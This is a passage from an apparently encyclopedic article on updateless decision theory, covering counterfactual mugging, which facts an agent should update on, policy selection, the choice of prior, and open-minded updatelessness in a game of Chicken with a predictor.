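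The results depend on assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong. The model that led to the algorithm assumes that the probabilities of later observations change in proportion to the probabilities of the agent's actions, so that the effects of small changes add up. The case for leaving decisions to later selves also assumes that taking an action now is worth no more than the agent expects it to be worth when it decides later. Suppose an agent currently values one action at 5 and another at 4, and expects that an hour's thought will leave the first at 5 and move the second to either 8 or 0, with equal chances. Deciding now is worth 5, while thinking first is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, as in Good's theorem. The assumption fails if the agent's later estimates will be predictably wrong, or if an opponent can see a commitment made today but isn't clever enough to foresee tomorrow's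 decision.

UDT1.01 also doesn't supply the estimates it uses. For now, it only describes how an agent should use good estimates if it has them. Diffractor tried to get them from a logical inductor, which is designed to form reasonable beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished, but this didn't work. One obstacle is that the algorithm may need beliefs about exponentially many possible futures, far more than an inductor can list. Diffractor found a way for an inductor to hold these beliefs implicitly, so that the agent could ask for any one of them afterwards, but this was not enough to make the combination work. Also, an inductor's current estimate of an action is guaranteed to match its expected future estimate only in the long run, but the agent may have to decide early.

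### Updating on computations but not on observations

A simpler proposal is to make the agent updateful about what it calculates and updateless about what it senses. It would pay Omega in the coin version, because the report that the coin landed heads is an observation. In the pi version, it would refuse once it had calculated that the digit was odd.

This proposal would stop the regress at the first step. The estimated value of a policy is the result of a calculation, so the agent may respond to it without planning for other results it might have reached. Defenders also like that the proposal never penalizes clear thinking, because the agent is always free to use its conclusions. They expect it to keep most of the benefits of updateless choice, since predictors who respond to an agent's general character are common in real life, while games like the pi game seem rare.

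The claim about clear thinking needs a qualification, because Omega can penalize thinking even though the proposal itself does not. In the pi game, an agent that updates on its calculations does better if it commits itself before it calculates the digit. Defenders can accept this drawback for the sake of a workable theory, and the drawback is minor if such games are as rare as they think.

Critics object that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we cannot cleanly divide truths that depend on meaning alone from truths that depend on how the world is. The difficulty is also practical. Suppose an agent reads the digit from the screen of somebody else's computer. What it reads is an observation, so the agent plans as if it had not yet seen the digit, and it pays when the digit is odd. It would have refused if it had done the same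 calculation on its own processor, and it is hard to see why the choice of machine should be worth $450.

One reply is to draw the line at the agent's input channel instead of along the distinction Quine attacked. Given a prior over possible worlds and a known input channel, we can define an agent that is updateless about everything that arrives through the channel and updateful about every calculation it performs internally. This definition is precise and settles the case of the screen, even if the result looks arbitrary. But an embedded agent has no such channel to start with, and it may be unclear whether a borrowed computer belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. A designer could give the agent a definite rule by declaring that certain memory cells are the input channel, but whether the rule was good would depend on which cells the designer chose.

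There is also some reason to think that the source of the information is the wrong thing to look at. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a game with two random bits. The second bit matches the first with a probability of 3/4. If the second bit is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid on 0, and if it is 0, Omega asks for $1. The agent may look at the first bit beforehand. If it doesn't look and always pays, it expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. If it looks, and pays only when the first bit is 1, it expects

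0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents

So the agent should update on the first bit, even though it is an ordinary observation. However, this calculation assumes that when Omega asks what the agent would have done on a 0, it keeps the first bit's actual value. Suppose Omega instead imagines both bits as 0. The agent that looks would refuse in that case, so it never receives the $2, and one time in eight it sees a 1 followed by a 0 and pays the $1. On average it loses 12.5 cents, so it would do better to fix its policy without looking.

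The post's general rule is to update on everything the predictor holds fixed in its counterfactual and then choose a policy for the rest. The proof is Good's theorem with policies in place of actions. It uses ordinary probability, so it does not strictly apply to logical inductors, but it gives a clear reason why neither "computation" nor "observation" is the right category for deciding what to update on. The right boundary depends on what other agents hold fixed when they predict this one, which the agent may not know.

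Other agents may also exploit conclusions that the agent reaches by reasoning alone. In the blackmail case, the agent might have the researcher's source code and work out from it that the researcher will release the virus. The agent did not learn this through its senses, so under the proposal it treats the conclusion as settled and prepares to pay. If the researcher predicted this, the blackmail succeeds just as it did against an agent that updates on everything. Reasoning about what others will do is a large part of any negotiation, so situations like the pi game may be much more common than the game itself.

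If every agent declined to exploit the others' reasoning in this way, each could safely go along with the rest. But agents with different priors may not settle on the same convention, and none can establish it alone. An agent could protect itself in other ways, such as signing a contract or building a second agent that will not reconsider. To do this in the pi game, it would have to think of the game, judge how likely it was, and bind itself, all before it happened to calculate the digit.

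## Choosing which information decisions may depend on

To protect itself in the pi game, an agent needs to keep one digit from affecting whether it pays. It could still let most of its other calculations and observations guide it as usual. Neither "update on computations" nor "update on observations" describes such an agent. In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness about the results of reasoning, described the choice more generally, with the agent deciding separately for each fact whether its decisions may depend on it.

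### Commitments as sets of facts

In Soto's terms, an agent updates on a fact if some of its actions would have been different had the fact been different. So someone who has worked out that the digit is odd, but would act the same way if it were even, has not updated on that fact. A commitment is then a set of facts that the agent undertakes to keep from affecting its actions.

With three facts, p, q and r, the agent has eight possible commitments, each defined by the set of facts it ignores. If the set is empty, the agent updates on everything. If it contains all three, the agent acts the same way whatever the facts turn out to be. The six sets in between make the agent partly updateless. Ignoring p and q is more updateless than ignoring p alone, but ignoring only p can't be ranked against ignoring only q, because each agent responds to a fact that the other ignores. Ordered this way, the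 commitments form a lattice. Of the 28 pairs of commitments, 9 can't be ranked, and with ten facts the proportion rises to about 89 per cent. A single number therefore can't specify how updateless an agent should be.

An updateless agent chooses ex ante which facts its actions will depend on. Ignoring every fact would be a bad choice for almost any agent, and Wei Dai's theory does not require it. The AI in his urn problem changes its prediction after every ball because the policy that looks best ex ante requires it to. The lattice shows some of the options, but there are finer ones, such as ignoring a fact with a probability of one half, or ignoring five facts unless the agent learns that at least three of them are true. An agent could also make a provisional commitment, which it normally keeps but may reconsider after a calculation that takes a lot of compute.

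There are infinitely many facts an agent might learn, so it cannot decide about them one by one. It needs a filter, a program that accepts some facts and rejects others. An infinite collection of facts has more subsets than there are programs, so most subsets have no program that selects them. The agent also has only a partial idea of which facts it could learn and which of them its filter will accept.

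Suppose the filter rejects any message that contains the word "Omega". The agent can easily predict what it will do, but it blocks news about a watchmaker called Omega and lets through messages about a predictor with a different name. A better filter might pass each message to a copy of the agent's general reasoning and ask whether the agent should respond to it. But then the agent cannot predict the copy's decision, and the copy has already reacted to the information the filter was supposed to keep out. Studying the filter first does not avoid this, because the agent will then act on what it learns about the filter, so at some point it has to stop studying and commit to a filter.

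Soto thinks it is acceptable to commit to a filter one only partly understands. People do this when they appoint a judge because she is fair, without knowing how she will rule. But he also takes this partial understanding as a reason not to commit while very ignorant.

The facts are also logically connected. Suppose an agent commits to ignore whether one digit of pi is odd and to update on everything else. If it then learns that the next digit is even and that the two digits add up to an odd number, it can work out the fact it meant to ignore. To keep its commitment, it has to ignore one of the other two facts too, and the commitment does not specify which. Soto suspects that a list of facts with no such connections, if one exists, would look strange and complicated.

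### One digit, two games

Suppose an agent will face the pi version of counterfactual mugging, in which paying has an ex ante value of $450. It will also enter a quiz that pays $200 for correctly saying whether the same digit is odd or even. The agent could calculate the digit before either game. As before, using the digit in Omega's game reduces its value to zero. An agent that doesn't use the digit in the quiz has to guess, which wins $100 on average.

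| Where the agent uses the digit | Omega's game | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $450 | $100 | $550 |
| In both games | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Only in Omega's game | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Only in the quiz | $450 | $200 | $650 |

An agent that had to use the digit either everywhere or nowhere would face a trade-off. If the quiz paid more than $900, the agent would do better to use the digit everywhere. But using the digit only in the quiz is best whatever the quiz pays, so an agent that foresees both games can get the benefits of both learning and planning.

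This best option does not appear in a lattice of facts alone, because the agent uses the same fact in one decision and ignores it in another. To include it, the agent has to choose whether each decision may depend on each fact. One fact and two decisions give the four rows above, but ten facts and ten decisions give 2^100 options. These options cover only whether the agent responds to a fact, and a policy also has to specify how. Demski made a similar point when a reader suggested that an agent could simply commit to ignoring the result of Omega's coin. He replied that not all information falls neatly into what to ignore and what to update on, so an agent should ask how it wants to react to each piece.

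The agent has to foresee both games to work out that the last row is best, but it might still get the $650 if it foresaw only one. If it thought only of Omega's game, it could commit to paying there and use the digit everywhere else. If it thought only of the quiz, it could use the digit only there. Each plan makes one exception to a default, and the default covers every situation the agent has not foreseen. Using the digit by default costs the agent $450 whenever an unforeseen predictor plays Omega's game, and ignoring it by default costs $100 in every unforeseen quiz. So the agent should use the digit by default only if it expects more than 4.5 unforeseen quizzes for every unforeseen game like Omega's.

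It is hard to see how the agent could estimate that ratio. As *Embedded Agency* points out, an embedded agent has to rely on models that fit inside the environment they describe, so there will always be uses of a fact that it has not modelled. *Predictable Exploration* is more hopeful, arguing that an agent can gain a lot by making policies about a small number of key beliefs. That seems right for the pi game, where the agent needs to protect only one digit. But the post calls for a "sensibly small" policy and admits that the meaning of "sensible" is unclear, which is the difficulty Savage had with small worlds.

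### Learning everything and deciding later what to use

An agent can't avoid the choice by learning the digit and then deciding whether to use it. It can ignore something it knows, but its method for deciding whether to ignore the digit must itself either depend on the digit or not.

If the method takes account of the digit, the agent sees that ignoring an odd digit would lose it $100 and gain it nothing, so it decides to use the digit and refuses to pay, as Omega has predicted. If the method ignores the digit, the agent pays, but it is then following a rule that it could have adopted before it knew the digit, and it has to judge that rule by beliefs that leave the digit out. The agent is then simply being updateless about the digit and has not combined the advantages of both approaches.

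Readers of Soto's work proposed keeping dangerous knowledge in a sealed part of the agent until the agent needed it. The agent would still need a rule for when to open the seal, and that rule could either depend on the contents or not. The proposal does show that the order in which an agent learns things matters less than it might seem. An agent can have the digit in its memory, choose a policy using its old probability of one half, and then apply the policy to the digit, as long as the digit plays no part in choosing the policy.

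Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected to Soto's account for a related reason. He does not see updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. In his view, a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody specifically punishes it for learning something. An updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted it to react in that situation. The agent can know that the digit is odd and still pay.

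Soto agreed. He had sometimes described updateless agents as "scared" of information, but he meant that they decide in advance whether their actions will depend on it. He is concerned with how they should decide. The more an agent's actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to some situations, but the more easily other agents can exploit it. Soto holds that no rule independent of the agent's beliefs can settle when to allow this dependence, so agents with different priors will decide differently, and each must decide before it knows whether it has chosen well.

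Yudkowsky is right about an ideal planner, which collects $650 in the quiz example without ever avoiding the digit. His exception for punishment also fits Schwarz's two-box example, where the predictor responded to the act of looking. But Yudkowsky's description of learning assumes that the past self had a view about what to do in the situation that arises. If the past self never considered quizzes, the agent has to work out what that self would have wanted, and the answer depends on which beliefs and how much further thought the agent attributes to it. Soto's point therefore holds despite the objection, although his talk of fear made it look weaker than it is.

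When Soto began working with Demski on a model based on logical inductors, he hoped to reconcile learning with updatelessness. He came to think that the trade-off between them was fundamental, and that what to update on was a "free parameter", which the theory itself does not determine.

### How long to think before choosing a policy

One way to choose which information decisions may depend on is by time. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that runs a logical inductor for a short while and uses the inductor's estimates to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's state after much more computation and returns an action. The agent is therefore updateless only about what it works out after choosing the policy.

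In the pi game, this agent pays as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute. If the digit is easier, the agent can choose its policy sooner, but with cruder beliefs. An inductor that had barely started might, for no good reason, give an even digit a probability of 1/20. Paying looks better only if that probability is above 1/11, so the agent would adopt the policy of refusing. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent has to take stranger possibilities seriously to accept the bet for digits that are easier to compute.

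Policy selection also deals with the agent-simulates-predictor problem, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can calculate exactly what the predictor will do, so it knows whether the closed box contains $1,000,000. Either way, also taking the visible $1,000 leaves it $1,000 richer, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn that agents like this take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent with too little computing power to work out the prediction might have received the $1,000,000.

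If the agent instead chooses its policy at a stage that the predictor can reproduce, the predictor will respond to the policy. The agent therefore does best with a policy of taking only the closed box, even after it has worked out what is inside. It can do slightly better if the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take that box alone. The agent can then take both boxes just under 5 per cent of the time, for an expected total of almost $1,000,050.

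The agent has to choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs and early enough for the predictor to reproduce its thinking. Suppose its beliefs become sensible after ten minutes, the predictor can reproduce an hour of its thinking, and the digit of pi takes a day to compute. Any time between ten minutes and an hour then works for both problems. If the predictor can reproduce only five minutes, no time works for Newcomb's problem. The agent may not know which of these cases it is in, and finding out would take some of its thinking time.

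The starting information matters as well as the time. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only after predicting that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. If it chooses its policy before it has inferred that it exists, it sees that it will exist only if it plants, so it adopts a policy of planting. If its starting axioms describe the agent itself, or if it begins with some sensory data, it can infer that it exists before it chooses anything. It then has no reason to plant, so the creator predicts that it won't and doesn't run it.

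Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how long the early stage should last. He also thinks no choice of length will solve a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as an experiment. Experiments here are random trials by which the agent learns what its actions lead to. Demski sketches a proof from which the agent would conclude that crossing always ends badly. A shorter early stage delays the agent's discovery of this proof, but as long as the stage gets longer on later problems, the agent eventually finds it and stops crossing. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

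In the same discussion, Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't repeat the method, using a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Soto answered that each extra layer gives more protection against harmful knowledge but makes the agent take its first decision when it knows even less. He called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable". On his account, choosing too early means having updated on too little, and choosing too late means having updated on too much. An agent could avoid both errors only if it knew exactly which information it wanted, which would require having already thought at length or having been lucky with its prior.

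This shows that no method works for every possible prior, but an agent's chances may still be good, because there may be a long period between too early and too late, as in the example with an hour and a day. Soto accepts this, and thinks researchers should look at the beliefs people actually have and the situations they actually face. Demski had also suggested relying on human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He thought errors in either direction could be serious. An AI that was too updateless might let entities we don't believe exist control its behaviour, and one that was too updateful might miss chances to cooperate.

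### How far back the prior should lie

One can ask how far back in its history an agent should look for the beliefs it uses to judge a policy, instead of how long it should think before choosing one. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth (2025) reports spending a week with many of the developers of updateless decision theory (UDT) without finding agreement on this. The strongest view is that the agent should go back as far as possible, even to before its own creation, in case somebody read its code when deciding whether to create it. The flower-planting agent shows how this could benefit an agent. But at that point the agent would have known only what pure reason could establish about the universe.

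Wyeth's main objection is that a prior which captures nothing about reality is a set of mistaken beliefs. An agent that updates can hope to correct those beliefs as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent may act on them forever. If its prior also covers mathematics, it could follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

The danger is real but narrower than this suggests, because an agent with a mistaken prior can still respond well to evidence. If the photographer begins with some doubt about the forecast, he can plan to stop relying on it after a run of failures. The mistake becomes permanent when what happens in one possible world depends on what the agent would do in another.

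For example, suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of 0.99 to No-mega, who pays $1,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Under that prior, paying Omega has an expected value of $4.50 and refusing has an expected value of $990, so the best policy is to refuse. The agent will still refuse if it later finds overwhelming evidence that Omega exists and No-mega doesn't, because it judges policies by its prior, which gave a 99 per cent chance that No-mega would reward it for refusing in exactly these circumstances.

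The agent could start later, for example shortly after its creation, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. Wyeth asks why it would not just make its commitments then, and answers that it can't think through every useful commitment at once. It has to work out later what it should have committed to, so updateless decision theory is partly a theory about agents with limited computing power. It lets such agents honour commitments they never had time to make.

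One attraction of looking further back is stability. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that an agent following the original version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. An updateful agent that expects to meet Omega would prefer to become one that pays. However, the theorem assumes that the agent has a coherent prior and knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and no embedded agent meets the second condition.

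Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future. LessWrong contributors call this approach "Son of EDT", because an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) designs its own successor. Such an agent would do well in problems like Newcomb's if it had anticipated them. It would refuse to pay Omega in Nesov's original puzzle, where the agent learns of the game only after the coin toss. But Wyeth thinks success in anticipated problems is arguably all one can reasonably ask.

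Son of EDT still has the problem of the starting point. If the agent can rewrite itself freely, it may do so as soon as it starts running, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth sees two reasons for hope. The agent can use whatever mathematics it has worked out by the time of each change, and it might need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should change at all. He would also welcome a prior that makes almost all commitments look bad until the agent is wise enough to judge them, but he doesn't know of one. Whoever designed such a prior would be deciding when the agent was wise enough.

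Soto has suggested a compromise between these positions, which he thinks describes real agents better than complete updatelessness does. A small, slow-learning part of the agent chooses policies for a larger, faster part. If the small part concludes that paying Omega is right, the agent keeps paying for a long time, but the small part continues to learn and may eventually recommend something else. Such an agent would stop refusing Omega some time after it became clear that No-mega did not exist. Its designer would have to choose how slowly the small part learns.

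In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar difficulty from evidential decision theory. He suspects that attractive versions of the theory require agents to follow the policy they would have committed to from a standpoint that "forgets" some of what they now know. He is not convinced by the objection that such agents knowingly accept less money, but he finds it "extremely unclear" which standpoint they should use and what policy they would choose from it. An earlier self without most of an agent's knowledge is in many ways a different agent, so choosing how much to forget resembles choosing whose instructions to follow.

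### In what sense the choice is arbitrary

The claim that what an agent updates on is arbitrary can mean several things, and it may be true in one sense but false in another.

The choice depends on the agent's prior over the situations it might face, so two agents with different priors can correctly choose differently. Suppose an agent must use the digit of pi in every decision or in none. If it thinks it is as likely to meet Omega as to enter the quiz, it should ignore the digit, but if it thinks the quiz is nine times as likely, it should use it.

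Even for a single agent, the choice depends on when it is made, since the best policy in the pi game changes once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd. Policy selection picks one such moment, but Demski says that viewing a problem with different amounts of processing power gives a series of views, none of which stands out as the correct one, though some have most of the properties we would want.

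The way an agent describes its information also affects which parts of it the agent can choose to respond to. Suppose two agents can each learn two facts about a pair of digits of pi. The first agent's facts are whether the first digit is odd and whether the second digit is odd. The second agent's facts are whether the first digit is odd and whether exactly one of the digits is odd. Either pair of facts determines the other, so the agents can learn exactly the same things. But if each agent chooses which facts on its own list to respond to, only the first can respond just to whether the second digit is odd, and only the second can respond just to whether exactly one digit is odd.

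Finally, people may agree on the prior, the moment and the description and still disagree about what a rational agent should do. Two people might both accept that paying was worth $450 before the agent knew the digit, but disagree about whether this is still a reason to pay once the digit turns out to be odd. If no principle of rationality settles their dispute, the choice is arbitrary in a stronger sense, because no further information about the agent would settle it either.

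A defender of updateless decision theory can reply that nothing is arbitrary once a prior is given. Expected value ranks ignoring p against ignoring q, which the lattice can't do, and it also ranks every mixed or conditional commitment. In the quiz example, one row of the table has a higher expected value than the others, so the agent has a reason to pick it. Ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify the prior either, and few people think this makes every Bayesian decision arbitrary.

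This reply works against the argument that gaps in the lattice make the options impossible to compare. The lattice orders commitments by how much they ignore, not by how good they are. The reply also removes most of the dependence on description if the agent considers every policy, because both ways of listing the two digits allow the same complete policies.

The reply is less successful for the dependence on a moment. An embedded agent's prior is not "given" in the way the reply requires. Even if the designer has written a prior down, the agent can consult it only by calculating, so the commitment that looks best may change with the length of the calculation. *Doubts about Updatelessness* therefore treats policy selection as only partly updateless, since the agent has already responded to whatever it computed before it chose. The prior also cannot settle whether the agent should keep following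 it. Paying is the best policy according to the prior, but the person who wants to refuse is asking why the agent should still be using that prior.

A choice that depends on a prior or a moment can still be a bad one. If an agent uses the digit only when Omega asks for money, it gives up $550 compared with the best option, and no reasonable prior about the two games would have justified this. Some general guidance may also be possible. Soto thinks agents might notice that learning about certain subjects is usually safe, and then learn freely about those and be cautious only about the rest. Wyeth suggests that people who debate decision theory are already choosing a policy for an agent, using everything they know about agents. They have evidence that a newly created agent would lack.

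The defender's reply also assumes that the prior contains every possibility that matters to the commitment. *Open-minded updatelessness* starts with an agent that commits before thinking of a possibility that would have changed its plan.

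## Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

Halfway through a board game, a player may discover a rule that changes the whole game. The rule had never occurred to her, so she had no opinion about it, not even that it was unlikely. *Open-minded updatelessness*, published in 2023 by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, addresses what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its policy did not take into account.

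### Unawareness and low probability

Suppose two agents have a policy of paying Omega. The first assigns a probability of 0.001 to the existence of No-mega, who rewards agents that refuse to pay. The second has never thought of No-mega. They act alike for now, but only the first can plan for No-mega or learn about it. If the first agent finds evidence that is a million times more likely if No-mega exists, its odds move from 999 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

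Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it a probability of zero. An agent that is certain No-mega doesn't exist can still have a policy with an entry for meeting No-mega, but an unaware agent has neither that entry nor a probability for No-mega's existence. Unawareness also differs from logical uncertainty, because someone who doesn't know whether a digit of pi is odd or even has thought of both answers.

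Conditionalization can't introduce a new possibility. Calculating the probability of Z after learning E requires the earlier probability of "Z and E", which an agent that had never conceived of Z doesn't have. If the agent thought that X and Y covered every case, it gave "X or Y" a probability of 1. Conditionalizing never lowers a probability of 1, so no probability is left for Z whatever the agent learns. Philosophers of science call this the problem of new theory, which de Heide discusses in *Bayesian learning* (2021).

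The arguments for planning to conditionalize do not help here either, because they cover only evidence the agent has listed beforehand. The agent can adopt a general rule for handling discoveries, but it can't plan a response to this particular discovery.

### Adding a possibility to old beliefs

The best-known general rule is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already knew about, their ratio should stay the same when it adds another:

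P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

For example, a customer finds a shop shut and thinks the owner is either ill (0.6) or travelling (0.4). A passer-by mentions that the town has a local holiday, which she had never heard of. If she gives this explanation a probability of 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of three to two, so they get 0.48 and 0.32. If she later learns that the holiday is on another day, conditionalizing takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4. But keeping the old ratio doesn't determine the probability of the new explanation, and she could have given it 0.9 and the others 0.06 and 0.04.

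In 2021 the philosopher Anna Mahtani, and separately Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argued that reverse Bayesianism can't be a general rule, because becoming aware of something may affect the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. For example, you think your neighbour is as likely to be at home as away, and then you see a light in the window. You expect a light with a probability of 0.95 if the neighbour is at home, and of 0.05 if the house is empty, since people sometimes leave lights on by accident. The odds are 19 to 1 that the neighbour is at home. Then you hear for the first time about timers that switch lamps on. If you think half of those who go away use one, the probability of a light in an empty house rises to 0.525, and the odds fall to about 1.8 to 1. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the odds at 19 to 1, because you had already thought of both "at home" and "away".

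A defender could say that you should instead preserve the ratio between "at home" and "away, with a light left on by accident". This was also 19 to 1, because before you knew of timers, an accident was the only way an empty house could have a light on. But you can't preserve both ratios unless you give timers a probability of zero, so the defender needs a way to choose between them. In this example, both ratios change. Half of the people who go away now use timers, so an accident is only half as likely as you thought, and the odds of "at home" against an accident become 38 to 1.

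An agent could instead set some probability aside from the start for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. The customer might begin with 0.54 for illness, 0.36 for travel and 0.10 for the catch-all. When she hears of the holiday, she can move 0.04 to it from the catch-all and leave the other two unchanged. But she also has to know how well the catch-all explains her evidence, which means knowing how likely the shop is to be shut if the cause is something she can't imagine. De Heide describes two versions of a theory by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that deal with this differently. One uses algebraic symbols for the unknown numbers, which then appear in every result. The other gives up absolute probabilities and uses only the probability of each hypothesis given that the truth is on the current list. When the list grows, the agent chooses a probability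 for the new hypothesis and reduces the others in proportion, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

De Canson (2020) defends the catch-all more firmly in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*. She argues that nobody should be completely certain of anything they haven't observed, so an agent should never be certain that its list of possibilities is complete. It therefore needs a catch-all whether or not it ever thinks of anything new. On her view, becoming aware of a possibility means dividing an old one more finely, and a probability for the catch-all is no harder to justify than one for other claims about the unobserved. This is a good answer for an agent that only wants sensible beliefs. An agent that wants a policy also has to decide what to do if the catch-all is true, and that depends on what the unknown possibility is.

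Letting in hypotheses late can also keep the agent from converging on the truth. De Heide shows that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees convergence, even when the truth is on the agent's list. Suppose that a coin is fair and that "fair" is one of the agent's hypotheses. After twenty tosses, somebody proposes that the coin was bound to land in exactly the sequence it did. If the agent gives this hypothesis a prior probability of one in a thousand and then credits it with predicting all twenty tosses, it becomes about 1,000 times as probable as "fair". The next toss has an even chance of refuting it, but somebody can always propose another of the same sort. De Heide's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. The agent treats it as having predicted the past as well as the agent itself did, so its probability starts at the prior and rises only if it predicts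 later tosses better than the agent does.

### Alice and the predictor that always dares

Commitments make the problem worse, because an agent that has bound itself may know what it overlooked and still act as if it didn't know. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One driver, a predictor, moves first and foresees perfectly how the other, Alice, will respond. Alice sees the predictor's move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares (drives straight on) and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and they crash.

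A normal predictor does whatever is best for itself given Alice's policy. It dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare, and swerves if she would dare anyway. So if all predictors are normal, Alice should adopt a policy of always daring, even though an updateful Alice who had just seen a predictor dare would swerve, losing 1 instead of 10.

But there may also be predictors that dare whatever Alice does. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call these predictors crazy, though such a predictor could be rational and have unusual preferences. They add that in realistic bargaining, Alice is more likely to be surprised by an opponent committed to an idea of fairness she has never heard of. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor always dares. If Alice always dares, she gets 0 from a normal predictor and −10 from one that always dares, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she yields to any predictor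 that dares, both kinds will dare and she will get −1. She should therefore yield if p is greater than 1/10.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Predictor that always dares | Value if p = 0.05 | Value if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Yield to a predictor that dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Now suppose Alice commits herself before she has thought of predictors that always dare. She chooses to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Instead it dares, and only then does she realize that such predictors might exist. (She might also wonder if her eyes are deceiving her, but the example leaves this aside.)

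A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, so Alice dares and crashes. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with, had it known of all the possibilities it knows of now. It then follows the policy that looks best by that prior among those consistent with its past actions. If Alice is open-minded and decides that p should have been 0.5, she yields.

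Open-mindedness isn't the same as updating. If Alice decides that p should have been 0.05, she concludes that always daring was the better policy and sticks to it. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she knows she is facing the kind that will not swerve. She drives into it anyway, for the same reason that she would pay Omega after seeing the coin land heads, whereas an updateful Alice would yield whatever p was.

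Another problem with closed-mindedness is that the plan may become impossible to carry out. The newly discovered rule of the board game might forbid the move the player had committed to. She could then fall back on open-mindedness or pick the permitted policy most like her old one, but the second option requires a way to measure how similar two policies are.

### An opponent that controls what Alice notices

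An open-minded Alice gives normal predictors a reason to bluff. Her policy now needs one entry for seeing a predictor dare when she has thought only of normal predictors, and another for seeing it dare once she has also thought of predictors that always dare. Suppose p is 0.5, so she dares in the first case and yields in the second. A normal predictor can foresee this, so it dares. That makes her think of predictors that always dare, and she yields. She gets −1 against this predictor, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

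Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent exploitable if some kind of opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent's best policies then do worse against that opponent than its earlier best policies did. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the ex ante best policy under its revised prior, so they define two versions of open-mindedness. Under the first, the agent always follows the ex ante best policy, even though opponents will sometimes exploit it. Under the second, it does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before the discovery. In the example with p at 0.5, the unexploitable Alice always dares, which she now values at −5, when she could have had −1.

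They prefer the version that accepts exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior, she thinks it is worth losing 1 to a bluffing predictor to avoid losing 10 to a real one. She would also have accepted this loss if she had been fully aware from the start, because she would have planned to yield and normal predictors would have taken advantage. On this view, open-mindedness only gives others an incentive to tell Alice things she would have wanted to know anyway.

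That defence works when one discovery makes Alice fully aware. It is weaker when she makes discoveries one at a time and an opponent chooses which. Suppose she also hasn't thought of the other drivers who are watching and will take advantage of her later if she yields, lowering her payoff by 5. With p at 0.5, yielding is then worth −6 and daring −5. If she knows about neither the spectators nor the predictors that always dare, she dares, which is the better policy. If she learns only about those predictors, she yields and does worse. A normal predictor therefore has an incentive to tell her about them and not about the spectators. Like the contestant in Monty Hall, she needs to know how the other party decides what to reveal, but she can't have a protocol for possibilities she hasn't conceived of.

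Another objection came from the writer who first described commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns about the others. He pointed out that if everyone revises their prior when they see unexpected behaviour, each can gain by being the first to behave unexpectedly. One reply is that someone's reconstructed prior may be harder to change than their current beliefs, since only behaviour they had never thought of changes it. He found this plausible but wanted to see how much of the problem it removed.

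An open-minded agent might therefore want to become closed-minded. Macé, Clifton and Kollin think it would need at least one of three reasons: open-mindedness might take too much computation, the agent might expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or other agents might respond better to a closed-minded agent. For example, a fixed policy may be easier for other agents to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

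### Demski's defence

Demski defended open-mindedness in 2024 with a longer version of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin once and returns every week to act on the result. If the agent lost the toss, Omega asks it for $100 each week. If the agent won, Omega pays it $10,000 for every week in which it would have handed over the $100 had it lost. The agent can afford the payments and values every extra dollar equally.

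An updateless agent pays every week, forever, because by its prior, paying is worth $4,950 each time, as in Nesov's original puzzle. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 and received nothing. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by this point, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of the coin.

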